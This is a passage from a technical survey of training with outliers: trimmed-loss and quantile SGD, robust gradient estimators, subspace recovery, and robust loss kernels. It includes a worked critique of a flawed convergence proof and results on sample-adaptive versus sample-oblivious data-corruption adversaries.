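where η is the step size and κ is below 1 if π is small enough. The last term creates an error floor. In the terms of the earlier bound for a single step, outliers chosen with probability π can bias the average gradient by up to πG.

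To estimate π, Haddock and colleagues consider an idealised case in which every outlier has a higher loss than every inlier. If p is the share of inliers and q is smaller than p, then

π ≤ exp(−2k(p − q)²).

With 10% outliers and q = ½, this bound is about 4% for a batch of 10 and about one in nine million for a batch of 50. The batch size no longer depends on the size of the dataset, but the outliers must have bounded gradients and conspicuously high losses. An adversary who places outliers among the inliers, like those at +1 in the toy problem, violates the assumption about high losses.

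Setting q = 1/k gives min-k-loss SGD, which Vatsal Shah, Xiaoxia Wu and Sujay Sanghavi proposed in 2020. This rule always updates on the example with the lowest loss in the batch. The large-batch theorem can't cover it if there is even one outlier, because the single kept example might be that outlier. In practice, the updates also often achieve very little, because the model already fits the lowest-loss example almost perfectly and its gradient is close to zero.

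Haddock and colleagues saw this in experiments with 200 data points. In one, they fitted a cubic curve after adding random errors with a standard deviation of 10 to 5% or 10% of the labels. When each method examined all 200 losses at every step, min-k-loss SGD stalled almost immediately, while quantile-k-loss SGD converged faster than ordinary SGD and to a more accurate curve. Min-k-loss SGD also stalled in logistic regression, and its clean loss rose during training with the hinge loss, another loss for classifiers.

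Min-k-loss SGD works better with small batches, because the lowest of a few losses is less likely to be near zero. On the cubic curve without ordinary noise, min-k-loss SGD with k = 5 was the most accurate method for a given number of loss evaluations. With ordinary noise, quantile-k-loss SGD had the lowest final error, and in both classification tasks it eventually overtook min-k-loss SGD.

These experiments barely test the worst-case theorem. All the outliers came from random errors or random label flips, although some of the flips affected only one class. Haddock and colleagues acknowledge that most of their settings don't meet the curvature condition. The best value of q was usually close to the share of inliers, but when the batch is the whole dataset, setting q to exactly that share just misses the requirement (1 − q)k > s. With 20 outliers among 200 examples and q = 0.9, the algorithm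 rejects exactly 20 examples, and they might all be outliers. The proof needs a rejected inlier to bound the losses of the kept examples, and in that case there isn't one.

### One training loop with two gradient estimators

In the robust gradient descent of Prasad and colleagues, only the estimator of the mean clean gradient depends on the outlier model. The algorithm uses one estimator for Huber contamination and another for heavy tails, but the training loop and its convergence theorem are the same for both.

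The theorem allows part of the estimation error to grow with the distance from the clean optimum:

‖gₜ − ∇F(wₜ)‖ ≤ aDₜ + b.

Putting this into the earlier argument for approximate gradients gives

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − η(μ − a))Dₜ + ηb.

Training therefore converges if a is smaller than the curvature μ, and it ends within b/(μ − a) of the clean optimum. Both the condition and the error bound depend on how small the estimator can make a and b.

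For Huber contamination, Prasad and colleagues use the mean estimator of Lai, Rao and Vempala. It first discards gradients that are obviously extreme and then measures how much the rest vary in each direction. In the half of the directions with the least variance, outliers can't have moved the mean far, so a plain average is good enough. The estimator repeats the procedure on the other half until a single direction remains. For linear regression with d parameters and noise level σ, the final error in a very large sample is of order

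σ√(ε log d),

which is close to the best possible order when the clean gradients have bounded variance.

For heavy tails, the estimator divides the gradients into blocks, averages each block and takes the geometric median of the averages. An extreme gradient spoils only the average of its own block, and the median ignores a few bad averages. If a failure probability of δ is acceptable, the final error is of order

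σ√(d log(1/δ)/n),

where n is the number of examples used at each step. This goes to zero as n grows. The assumptions are also mild, since the noise needs only a finite variance and the inputs need bounded fourth moments. The theorem for Huber contamination requires bounded fourth moments for the noise and bounded eighth moments for the inputs.

The heavy-tail estimator would lose its guarantee under Huber contamination. For a failure probability of 1%, it uses 17 blocks. Eight outliers can affect at most eight blocks, which leaves a majority intact. But if 1% of 10,000 gradients are outliers, each block contains about six of them. If all the outliers are at +1,000, every block average moves by about 10, and so does their median. Larger samples don't help, because the number of outliers per block grows with the size of the blocks.

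Without outliers (ε = 0), the Huber estimator has a weaker guarantee than the heavy-tail estimator. If the gradients have bounded fourth moments, the Huber estimator's error bound falls as n^(−3/8), ignoring logarithms. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes about 460 times as much data, compared with 100 times for the heavy-tail estimator.

The condition a < μ limits the outlier fraction under Huber contamination and determines how much data is needed under heavy tails. In linear regression, a is positive because the gradients vary more when w is far from the clean optimum. Under Huber contamination, the largest outlier fraction that the theorem allows is proportional to (μ/L)²/log d, where L/μ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. Under heavy tails, the number of examples needed per step is proportional to (L/μ)²d. If L/μ rises from 1 to 10, the largest allowed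 outlier fraction falls by a factor of 100, however much data is available, while the number of examples needed per step under heavy tails rises by a factor of 100.

In simulations with Huber contamination, Prasad and colleagues found that the error grew in proportion to ε rather than √ε. Their clean inputs and noise followed a bell curve, so this agrees with the lower floor for such data. Once ε was high enough, training never left its starting point. In simulations with heavy-tailed noise and 128 parameters, the robust method beat ordinary least squares, and its advantage shrank as the tails became lighter.

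### Recovering a subspace

In other cases, changing the outlier model affects how many outliers an algorithm can tolerate but not its speed or final error. Suppose each data point is a list of D numbers and the inliers all lie on a d-dimensional subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin. For example, pictures of one face under different lighting lie close to such a subspace. The task is to find the subspace when some points lie elsewhere.

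The standard method, principal component analysis (PCA), minimises the sum of squared distances from the points to the subspace, so distant outliers have a lot of influence. Minimising the sum of unsquared distances is more robust but harder to compute. Iteratively reweighted least squares does this through a series of weighted PCAs. In each round, a point's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the current subspace, so distant points count for less. A point exactly on the current subspace would get infinite weight, so the algorithm caps the weights.

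In *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery*, Lerman, Li and colleagues (2025) raise the cap as the fit improves. They prove that this version converges to the exact subspace from any starting point, and that the excess in the summed distance shrinks geometrically. The theorem requires the inliers to be well spread over their subspace and the outliers not to line up too strongly along any other, but it doesn't assume a distribution for the data. Lerman and colleagues then work out when these conditions hold for two kinds of outliers, with inliers that follow a bell curve.

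If the outliers also follow a bell curve, spread over all D dimensions on a scale similar to the inliers', the ratio of inliers to outliers must be at least of order

d/√(D(D − d)) + d/D.

The other kind of outlier can lie in any direction but must be at distance 1 from the origin. Inliers must then make up more than four fifths of the data. If the inliers' typical distance from the origin is also about 1, they must outnumber the outliers by a factor of order d.

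For a subspace of five dimensions in a space of 100, and ignoring constants, the first condition allows about ten outliers for every inlier, while the second requires about ten inliers for every outlier. Random outliers scatter over all 100 dimensions, so few of them support any one wrong subspace. An adversary can put all the outliers on a single line, but the inliers are spread over five directions, so they must outnumber the outliers several times over to outweigh them along that line.

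Oddly, the result for random outliers needs far more data. Its proof requires at least on the order of D³ log D points, which is several million in this example, while the result for arbitrary directions needs only on the order of d² log(2d) inliers, or a few dozen. Lerman and colleagues don't claim that the larger number is necessary. It comes from how they check the conditions for all subspaces at once.

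Neither result has an error floor, because the inliers lie exactly on the subspace. Lerman and colleagues expect that if the inliers were only close to the subspace, the algorithm would end near it rather than on it, but they leave the proof to later work.

### The guarantees side by side

In the table, "geometric" means the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step or round until it reaches its floor, if there is one. The orders of magnitude leave out constants, and those for robust gradient descent are for a loss with similar curvature in every direction.

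| Algorithm | Outlier model | Rate | Error floor | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative trimmed loss minimisation | Arbitrary wrong labels | Error at least halves each round | Order σ | Correct inputs and a large enough share of inliers |
| Iterative trimmed loss minimisation | Random wrong labels | Error roughly squares each round | Order σ³ᐟ² | Correct inputs, and wrong labels drawn without regard to them |
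| Quantile-k-loss SGD, large batch | At most s outliers with any labels | Geometric | None | Zero loss on every inlier at the clean optimum, k > 2s and enough curvature |
| Quantile-k-loss SGD, any batch | Outliers with bounded gradients that rarely pass the filter | Geometric | Grows with the chance of selecting an outlier | Zero loss on every inlier at the clean optimum |
| Robust gradient descent | Huber contamination | Geometric | Order σ√(ε log d) | Bounded higher moments and a small enough ε |
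| Robust gradient descent | Heavy-tailed noise | Geometric | None as n grows; order σ√(d/n) for a finite sample | Noise with mean zero and finite variance |
| Reweighted least squares | Bell-curve outliers | Geometric | None | Inliers exactly on the subspace, with an inlier-to-outlier ratio of at least order d/D when d is much smaller than D |
| Reweighted least squares | Outliers in any direction, at distance 1 | Geometric | None | Inliers exactly on the subspace, more than 80% inliers and a ratio of at least order d |

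## Can training reach the clean optimum with no assumption about the outliers?

Theorems that let outliers take any value usually guarantee convergence only down to an error floor. Talak and colleagues wrongly claim that, with no assumption about how outliers are distributed, both plain SGD and their own algorithm can come as close as desired to the lowest clean loss. Their proof leaves out the gradient bias, and including it restores the error floor.

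### Weighting examples by their losses

A common way to make training more robust is to replace each loss fᵢ(w) with σ(fᵢ(w)), where σ (here a function, not a standard deviation) grows more slowly than the loss. Talak and colleagues call σ a robust loss kernel if its slope σ′ starts at 1 for small losses, never increases, and approaches 0 for large losses. By the chain rule, the gradient of σ(fᵢ(w)) is σ′(fᵢ(w))∇fᵢ(w), so the kernel gives each example a weight between 0 and 1.

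Most kernels have a parameter c that determines how large a loss must be before its weight drops. The table shows four kernels with c = 10, applied to the toy problem with all ten outliers at +10. At w = 1, where plain SGD ends up, each inlier has a loss of 0.5 and each outlier a loss of 40.5.

| Kernel | σ(r) | Weight σ′(r) | Inlier's weight | Outlier's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | min(r, c) | 1 below c, 0 above | 1 | 0 |
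| Geman-McClure | cr/(c + r) | c²/(c + r)² | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Welsch-Leclerc | c(1 − exp(−r/c)) | exp(−r/c) | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Charbonnier | 2c√(1 + r/c) | 1/√(1 + r/c) | 0.98 | 0.44 |

These four come from robotics and computer vision. Talak and colleagues show that many robust losses for classifiers have the same structure. For example, applying σ(r) = 1 − exp(−r) to the cross-entropy gives half the mean absolute error, and the weight is then the probability that the model assigns to the label. One loss on their list, symmetric cross-entropy, doesn't fit the definition. It includes ordinary cross-entropy as a term, so its weights never fall to zero.

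The algorithm builds on a 1996 result by Black and Rangarajan. In the version that Talak and colleagues use, minimising the sum of σ(fᵢ(w)) is equivalent to minimising the sum of

uᵢfᵢ(w) + Φ(uᵢ)

over both the parameters w and the weights uᵢ. The function Φ is a penalty for ignoring an example. For the Geman-McClure kernel it is c(1 − √u)², so ignoring an example completely costs c. With w held fixed, the best weight is exactly σ′(fᵢ(w)). The original result concerned squared errors, and the new version works for any non-negative loss.

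Talak and colleagues' adaptive alternation algorithm computes the weights from the current losses, takes one or more gradient steps with those weights, and repeats. It occasionally adjusts c so that the average weight equals ζ, the user's estimate of the share of inliers, because if each weight is the probability that an example is an inlier, the weights should add up to the number of inliers. With the truncated kernel, this rule keeps the share ζ of examples with the lowest losses, much as Shen and Sanghavi's trimming does.

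Adjusting c can let training recover from a bad start. Suppose the ten outliers are at +1,000 and training starts there. With the Geman-McClure kernel and c fixed at 10, the inliers' losses are so large that their weights are practically zero, and w stays near +1,000. If c is instead adjusted to keep the average weight at 0.9, the inliers have a weight of at least 0.89 even when the outliers have a weight of 1, so together they pull w away from the outliers.

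### What the theorems promise

As before, hᵢ(w) is the difference between an outlier's gradient and its clean gradient, which in regression is the one that the correct label would have given. Talak and colleagues assume that every example's clean loss is smooth and satisfies the PL condition, with constants L and μ. Choose a target excess loss a > 0 and any number M > 0. Their theorem on plain SGD then states that the expected excess clean loss falls below a, provided that the average of ‖hᵢ(w)‖² over the outliers stays below M throughout the run and the step size satisfies

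η < (μ/L) × min{1/L, a/(3εM + 2LΔ)}.

Here Δ is zero if a single w minimises every example's clean loss.

For the weighted algorithm, the condition is that the average of σ′(fᵢ(w))²‖hᵢ(w)‖² stays below M. Since no weight exceeds 1, this is easier to satisfy than without weights. Talak and colleagues conclude that weighting enlarges the "region of convergence".

A region of convergence is normally a set of starting points from which training succeeds. The paper's condition applies to the entire path, so a run that starts inside the region may leave it and lose the guarantee. The size of the region also depends on M, which can be any number as long as the steps are small enough. In linear regression with squared loss, hᵢ doesn't depend on w, so for a given M the region for plain SGD contains either every w or none. The comparison is therefore mainly about step size, because smaller outlier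 effects permit larger steps.

The weighted theorem has extra conditions, including that no example's clean gradient may point against the average clean gradient. Ordinary noise can violate this. For example, if half the inliers are at −1 and half at +1, then at w = 0.5 the average clean gradient is 0.5, but the gradient on an inlier at +1 is −0.5.

### The missing term

The theorem on plain SGD cannot be right, because it implies contradictory results for the same data. It sets no limit on the outlier fraction, so for ninety points at 0 and ten at +10, it applies whether the ten or the ninety are the outliers. It implies that w ends up near 0 in the first case and near 10 in the second. But SGD does not use any information about which points are outliers, so it does the same thing in both cases.

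*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same kind of argument to prove a lower bound for distributed training with Byzantine workers.

The theorem is far off on the toy problem. If the ten points at +10 are the outliers, then hᵢ = −10 for each of them, and M = 101 is large enough for every w. Both L and μ are 1, and Δ is 0. For a target of a = 0.01, the theorem requires a step size below about 0.00033 and guarantees an expected clean loss below 0.01. But SGD with such steps settles around w = 1, where the clean loss is 0.5.

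The mistake is in a lemma about how much progress each step makes. To first order in the step size, the expected reduction in clean loss is η times the inner product of the clean gradient and the average gradient that SGD uses. If h̄ is the average of hᵢ over the outliers, this inner product is

‖∇F(w)‖² + ε⟨h̄(w), ∇F(w)⟩.

The second term is negative when the outliers oppose the clean gradient. Talak and colleagues first include a correct lower bound for it but omit it from the next line. This leaves only the bound on the first term, 2μ(F(w) − F⋆), which implies that training makes progress wherever the clean loss is above its minimum. At w = 1 in the toy problem, the inner product is 1 + 0.1 × (−10) × 1 = 0, but the lemma implies it is at least 1. Between 0 and 1 the inner product is negative, so the average step increases the clean loss.

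The step is valid if h̄ is zero at every w that training visits, because the missing term then vanishes, or if the outliers' average pull never opposes the clean gradient. Both conditions restrict which outliers are allowed. The first is the zero-mean assumption that Talak and colleagues criticise as unrealistic when they discuss noise-tolerant losses.

The proof can be repaired without such an assumption by keeping the missing term. With b = ε‖h̄‖ for the length of the bias, the inner product is at least

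‖∇F(w)‖² − b‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ ½‖∇F(w)‖² − ½b² ≥ μ(F(w) − F⋆) − ½b².

Training then stops making progress once the excess clean loss reaches about b²/(2μ), the same floor that Ajalloeian and Stich found for biased gradients. Since b is less than ε√M, the floor is at most ε²M/(2μ). With M just above 100, this is about 0.5 in the toy problem, which is where SGD ends up. The corrected theorem still covers adversarial outliers, as long as their effects on the gradient are bounded. But M now limits how close training can get to the clean optimum, whereas in the original theorem it affected only the step size.

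Another step of the proof needs a smaller fix. Talak and colleagues state that the average loss satisfies the PL condition with constant μ whenever every example's loss does, but this isn't true in general. In linear regression with two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 10 degrees, each example's squared loss has a PL constant of 1, but their average has a constant of 0.0076. We can avoid the problem by assuming the PL condition directly for the average clean loss.

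### Does weighting close the gap?

The proof for the weighted algorithm uses the same argument and drops the corresponding term, in which each hᵢ is multiplied by its weight. Weighting shrinks this term but doesn't remove it.

Suppose the user slightly overestimates the share of inliers in the toy problem and sets ζ = 0.95. The 100 weights must then add up to 95. The 90 inliers can account for at most 90 of this, so each of the ten outliers must have a weight of at least ½, whichever kernel the user chose. If the outliers' weight is u, the average weighted gradient is

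0.95w − u,

which is zero at w = u/0.95. With small steps, training therefore settles at 0.53 or higher, where the clean loss is at least 0.14. A smooth kernel such as Geman-McClure meets all the conditions of the weighted theorem here, yet the theorem promises a clean loss below any target.

A better estimate of ζ can help, but the proof doesn't cover the runs in which it helps most. For any ζ, training settles where w = u/ζ, so it can reach the clean optimum only if the outliers' weight falls to zero. The proof excludes this case because it assumes every weight is at least some β > 0. (The theorem as printed puts this lower bound on σ, but the proof needs it for the slope σ′.) The truncated kernel gives zero weight to any loss above c, so the proof doesn't cover it either.

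A corrected theorem could require the lower bound β only for inliers. The same algebra as before then gives an error floor of

b²/(2β²μ),

where b is now the length of the bias from the weighted outliers. If the kernel gives every outlier a weight of zero and keeps β above zero for the inliers, the floor disappears. An adversary can prevent this by placing outliers so close to the inliers that no kernel can reject them without also rejecting inliers.

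Even then, weighting can usefully limit the bias, an effect the published theorems don't measure. For example, if an adversary places ten outliers together anywhere on the line, the Geman-McClure kernel with c fixed at 10 keeps the bias near the clean optimum to about 0.15 at most, which occurs when the outliers are at about +2.6. Under plain SGD, the adversary can make the bias as large as it likes. Outliers at +10 cause a bias of 0.03 with the kernel and 1 under plain SGD, while outliers at +1,000 cause a bias of less than a millionth with the kernel and 100 under plain SGD.

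Talak and colleagues posted the paper on 31 December 2024, and its page still listed only that version in January 2026. Web searches turn up no correction or published reply.

### Less variance, but sometimes more bias

The other half of the lemma is correct. It concerns the average squared length of the gradient on a randomly chosen example, which determines how much SGD's steps fluctuate. Talak and colleagues bound it by a term for the clean gradients plus

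3ε × the average of σ′(fᵢ(w))²‖hᵢ(w)‖² over the outliers.

Because the weight appears squared, an outlier with a weight of 0.1 contributes a hundredth as much as before. The bound holds even if the outliers don't cancel. It assumes that each hᵢ is at least as long as the example's clean gradient, but only to simplify the algebra.

Suppose there are five outliers at +10 and five at −10. Giving the outliers a fixed weight of 0.1 and the inliers a weight of 1 reduces the long-run variance of w from about 5η to about 0.055η when steps are small. A user could then take steps about 90 times as large with the same fluctuation.

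Talak and colleagues also state a less reliable lemma about variance for zero-mean outliers. Its formula gives zero variance when there are no outliers. That is wrong whenever inliers have noisy labels, because the gradient still depends on which example SGD picks. The proof omits this sampling variance.

Zero-mean outliers also may not cancel after weighting. Suppose one outlier is at +90 and nine are at −10. The mean of all 100 numbers is 0, so ordinary gradient descent finds the clean optimum. With the truncated kernel and ζ = 0.99, the algorithm discards the outlier at +90 and keeps the other nine, so it settles at −0.91. Weighting reduces the variance here but introduces a bias.

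### Did earlier analyses all assume a distribution?

At least two earlier papers on training with outliers don't assume an outlier distribution, although Talak and colleagues list them among seven that they say do. For example, Shen and Sanghavi's theorem on trimming covers arbitrary wrong labels and gives a separate convergence rate for that case.

The other is by Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020), who introduced min-k-loss SGD in *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*. They treat the outliers as a fixed set of examples whose individual minimisers all lie at least a certain distance from the clean optimum. They also observe that plain SGD does not converge to the clean optimum in this setting, which contradicts the later theorem.

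The central result of Shah and colleagues is that, if the outlier fraction is small enough and k is large enough, every stationary point of min-k-loss SGD within a certain region around the clean optimum is closer to that optimum than plain SGD's solution. In the toy problem with k = 2, the algorithm draws two numbers and uses the one with the lower loss. Near the clean optimum, it uses an outlier only if both numbers are outliers, which happens 1% of the time. It therefore settles around 0.1 instead of 1. With k = 3, it settles around 0.01.

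A larger k isn't always better, because it can trap the algorithm near the outliers. At w = 10 the outliers have the lowest losses, so the algorithm uses one whenever its sample of k points contains any. With k = 6 this happens 47% of the time, and the inliers pull w past the halfway point, where they begin to have the lower losses. With k = 7 it happens 52% of the time, and w stays on the outliers' side. Shah and colleagues derive a general condition for avoiding such traps, and note that a few extremely distant outliers can violate it in problems with many parameters.

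Sever, which is not on the list of seven, has a theorem that allows strong contamination, even for non-convex losses. Talak and colleagues cite Sever only among methods for robust linear regression, and contrast that literature with their own more general analysis.

The research on Byzantine workers is an even closer precedent. Ruan and colleagues trace its robust aggregation rules back to 2017. They make the same two assumptions about the clean loss as Talak and colleagues, smoothness and the PL condition, but their bound includes an error floor. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) also has a floor for strongly convex losses, where its algorithm converges exponentially fast to within a fixed error of the optimum. According to the paper, this error could be a constant.

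Elsewhere, Talak and colleagues claim more narrowly that nobody had analysed the region of convergence of stochastic gradient methods under arbitrary outliers. This may be true if "region of convergence" means the particular set they define. But the broader idea of proving convergence without assuming an outlier distribution was well established by 2024.

### Experiments with random outliers

Talak and colleagues test their algorithm on three tasks, with up to 90% outliers. They report the results as curves and pictures and give no accuracy figures in the text.

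The first task is linear regression with 1,000 examples. The ordinary label noise is drawn from the normal distribution N(0, 0.1), and outliers have an additional error drawn from N(0, 5). For each outlier fraction, Talak and colleagues averaged five trials of 10,000 steps, using one example per step and a step size of 0.0007. SGD did not settle, but weighting with the truncated or Geman-McClure kernel reduced the fluctuations and gave better results. Full gradient descent reached the clean optimum without any weights, so SGD's problem was variance rather than bias.

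In the second task, a neural network learns to classify the pictures in CIFAR-10 after a randomly chosen share of the labels has been replaced with labels drawn uniformly at random. Training lasted 500 passes through the data, with batches of 128 pictures. Three versions of the algorithm achieved higher test accuracy than SGD. Talak and colleagues take this to confirm that weighting enlarges the region of convergence, but they did not measure that region, and lower variance could also explain the improvement.

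The third task is to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs with Nerfacto, a neural network that predicts how the scene looks from new angles. Each pixel corresponds to a ray from the camera, and Talak and colleagues added uniform random noise to the rays of a randomly chosen share of the pixels. With 80% of pixels affected, training with the standard Adam optimiser produced no recognisable scene, but the truncated kernel produced a visually good one. The truncated kernel did best overall and still worked well at 90%.

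Talak and colleagues also plotted the training loss along a straight line between the two sets of trained parameters. As they varied the share of outliers, the loss changed shape around Adam's solution but stayed nearly the same around the solution found with the truncated kernel. This is good evidence that weighting helps with this kind of noise, though the proof doesn't cover the truncated kernel.

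The outliers in all three tasks are random rather than chosen to pull the model in a particular direction, so the experiments don't test the claim about arbitrary outliers. A simple test would make all the errors in the regression positive for large inputs and negative for small ones, or give all the mislabelled pictures of one class the same wrong label.

Shah and colleagues ran the second kind of test on CIFAR-10 with a version of min-k-loss SGD that keeps the lowest-loss 60% of each batch. The table gives test accuracies.

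| Wrong labels | Ordinary SGD | Lowest-loss selection | Training on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.1% | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| 20% | 72.3% | 77.8% | 84.4% |
| 30% | 64.0% | 66.5% | 84.7% |
| 40% | 52.4% | 53.6% | 84.4% |

Selecting by loss recovered about half of the lost accuracy when 10% of the labels were wrong, but almost none when 40% were wrong. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, it raised accuracy from 72.0% to 94.2% even with 40% of the labels wrong. Shen and Sanghavi's trimming did much better on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of errors, reaching 81.0% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong. The truncated kernel selects examples much as trimming does, so it might also do well, but Talak and colleagues did not test it on organised errors.

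## Does it matter what the adversary can see?

The wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 experiments were not tailored to the particular pictures in the training set. An attacker who can read the data before changing them might do more harm than one who must commit to a plan before seeing them. In the standard models, both attackers know the algorithm and the clean distribution, and they differ only in whether they have seen the examples drawn from it.

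Some algorithms fail when the adversary can see the examples before corrupting them. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that counts the heads in a number of fair coin tosses and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, it accepts about 1% of the time. A sample-oblivious adversary can bias the coin a little, which hardly changes this rate, but a sample-adaptive adversary can count the heads first and turn over at most 50 coins to reach a multiple of 100, so the test always accepts.

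To fix this, we can collect a million tosses, let the adversary corrupt them, and then run the test on a random sample of 10,000. The adversary doesn't know which tosses the test will use. The number of heads in the sample typically varies by about 50 from one sample to the next, so the test again accepts about 1% of the time.

### Running on a random subsample

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Blanc and Valiant prove that this repair works for every algorithm and every type of corruption their framework covers. Suppose an algorithm uses n examples. Draw m examples instead, let a sample-adaptive adversary corrupt them, and run the algorithm on n of them chosen at random. If m is of order

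n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴,

the sample-adaptive adversary can do no more than a sample-oblivious adversary could do to the original algorithm, up to a difference of ε in the probability of any outcome. (In this formula, ε has nothing to do with the outlier fraction.) For example, if the sample-oblivious adversary can make training fail at most 1% of the time and ε is 0.01, the sample-adaptive one can make it fail at most 2% of the time.

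The degree d is the number of values a single data point can end up with, counting its original value. An adversary who can only delete examples has d = 2, because each example either stays or goes. Flipping labels in a two-class problem also gives d = 2. An adversary who can rewrite all 1,000 bits of a data point has d = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes m a million times larger than when d = 2.

A small example shows why subsampling works. The clean data are again fair coin tosses, but now the adversary may change half of them. After seeing the sample, it changes the less common side to match the other, so all the tosses agree. Two tosses picked at random are then both heads or both tails, with equal probability. Independent draws from a distribution fixed in advance can't give this result, because the coin would have to be fair, and two independent tosses of a fair coin disagree half the time. But a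 sample-oblivious adversary could get the same result by tossing a coin beforehand to choose between all heads and all tails.

Blanc and Valiant's main lemma is that, after subsampling, every sample-adaptive corruption is close to a random choice among sample-oblivious corruptions. On average, the random choice does no more harm than the worst of its options, so an algorithm that withstands every option also withstands the random choice.

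To construct the random choice, the proof reveals the values of at most about √m random examples from the corrupted sample. The pinning lemma implies that n other random examples then behave nearly like independent draws from a fixed distribution. Because √m examples are a tiny part of the sample, revealing them hardly changes how the adversary could have corrupted the rest.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. If we ignore an unspecified constant and set d = 2 and ε = 0.1, an algorithm that uses 100 examples needs about 480 billion to choose from. A billion examples would be enough for an algorithm that uses about 20.

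Reducing ε tenfold multiplies m by 10,000, so a very low failure probability requires a very large m. For classification, Blanc, Huang and colleagues found a way to reach a failure probability of δ with less data, increasing the amount only in proportion to log(1/δ). The usual method is to train several models on separate parts of the data and pick the one that does best on another part. It can fail here because an adversary who sees all the data can coordinate the corruption across the parts.

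Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages of bounded quantities, don't need subsampling. Full gradient descent with clipped gradients uses data in essentially this way. They also cite a realistic method for selecting the relevant inputs in a regression. It succeeds when a sample-oblivious adversary adds examples but often fails when a sample-adaptive one does, a problem that subsampling would fix.

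The theorem compares adversaries who can make the same changes, so it doesn't imply that all adversarial outlier models are equivalent. Malicious noise in effect only adds examples, while nasty noise can also remove them. Suppose the labels encode a secret key that the algorithm must recover. If the adversary can only add examples, it can contradict a label, but the algorithm can detect from the contradiction that the label is unreliable. An adversary who can replace examples can reverse the label and leave no contradiction to detect.

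Blanc, Huang and colleagues use this idea to construct classification problems with a known input distribution in which efficient algorithms tolerate far more malicious noise than nasty noise. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the ratio between the two tolerable noise rates can be arbitrarily large. If an algorithm must work for every input distribution, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent, because removing examples only changes the input distribution.

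### Tasks in which seeing the sample helps

Blanc and Valiant also show that some increase in sample size is unavoidable, even when the adversary can only delete data. Suppose each record carries one of a million possible codes, all codes in use are equally common, and the task is to tell whether all million are in use or only 10,000. Among 1,000 records, there are about 50 matching pairs if 10,000 codes are in use, and usually none or one if all million are. The adversary may delete half the data. An adversary who must choose which codes to delete before seeing the records can only make matches more common, and with all million codes in use there would still be only about one pair. An adversary who sees the records first can delete the 50 or so duplicates, leaving no matches in either case.

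In general, with M possible codes, the task takes about √M examples against the sample-oblivious adversary and about M against the sample-adaptive one. The required sample size therefore grows from n to at least order n², compared with n⁴ in the theorem.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found that seeing the data helps the adversary in a more familiar problem, deciding whether the mean of bell-curve data is zero. For suitable parameters, if the problem requires n examples against a sample-oblivious adversary, it requires about n^(4/3) against a sample-adaptive one. For example, suppose the data have 10,000 dimensions with standard deviation 1 in each, the mean is either zero or of length 0.01, and just under 1% of the examples are outliers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give a million examples against the oblivious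 adversary and 100 million against the adaptive one.

A natural test adds up all the examples and measures the squared length of the sum. With a million examples, a true mean of length 0.01 adds about 10⁸ to the squared length. Outliers of ordinary size change it mainly by twice the inner product of their sum with the inliers' sum. If the adversary chooses the outliers before seeing the inliers, the two sums are nearly perpendicular, as random directions in 10,000 dimensions are, and the change is only about 2 × 10⁷. An adversary who has seen the inliers can shift every outlier towards the inliers' sum or away from it. A shift of one standard deviation per outlier is too small to stand out, but it changes the squared length by 2 × 10⁹, twenty times the effect of the true mean.

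Canonne and colleagues note that this advantage disappears when the task is to estimate the mean instead of testing whether it is zero. In the example, estimating the mean to within 0.01 takes about 100 million examples against either adversary. This matters for training because robust gradient descent estimates mean gradients. Canonne and colleagues also give evidence that any efficient test needs 100 million examples against either adversary, so the advantage may exist only for tests too slow to run.

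On infinite domains, an adversary can gain an unlimited advantage by seeing the sample. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a family of distributions that an algorithm can learn despite outliers added by a sample-oblivious adversary. With enough data, the algorithm's error comes arbitrarily close to a constant multiple of the outlier fraction. If the adversary sees the sample before adding outliers, no amount of data gives such a guarantee, because the adversary can add examples that make a sample from one distribution look like a sample from another.

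This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant's theorem, because the degree d can be infinite on an infinite domain, which makes m infinite too. Data stored on a computer have a finite degree, and Lechner and colleagues call their own problem "somewhat contrived".

### Reacting during training

The equivalence theorem depends on the adversary corrupting the sample before the algorithm chooses its random subsample. An adversary who watches the algorithm choose can make even a random sample unrepresentative. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with an attack from Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019). Suppose numbers arrive one at a time and the algorithm keeps a random tenth of them. The adversary always submits a number between the largest one kept so far and the smallest one discarded. Every number kept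 is then smaller than every number discarded, so the sample's median lies at the 5th percentile of all the numbers.

This attack needs numbers with more and more decimal places. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that if the sample only has to reproduce the frequencies of N given properties to a fixed accuracy, a sample size of order log N is enough even against this adversary.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, analyse an adversary who reacts during training. At each step, the next example is an outlier with a fixed probability, and the adversary chooses it after seeing the current parameters w. To bound the harm, pick any function λ of the parameters and write w′ for the parameters after the next step. Over a long run, the average loss is at most the largest possible value of

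loss(w) + E[λ(w′)] − λ(w),

where the adversary may pick the worst w and the worst outlier. The bound holds because the changes in λ cancel over a long run.

In the toy problem, let a tenth of the examples be outliers between −10 and +10, and measure the loss by w². For plain SGD, choosing λ(w) = w²/η gives a bound of 1 + 9η. At a step size of 0.01, an adversary that reacts can't push the average squared error above 1.09. Ten outliers fixed at +10 cause an error of 1.05, so the adversary gains almost nothing by reacting here.

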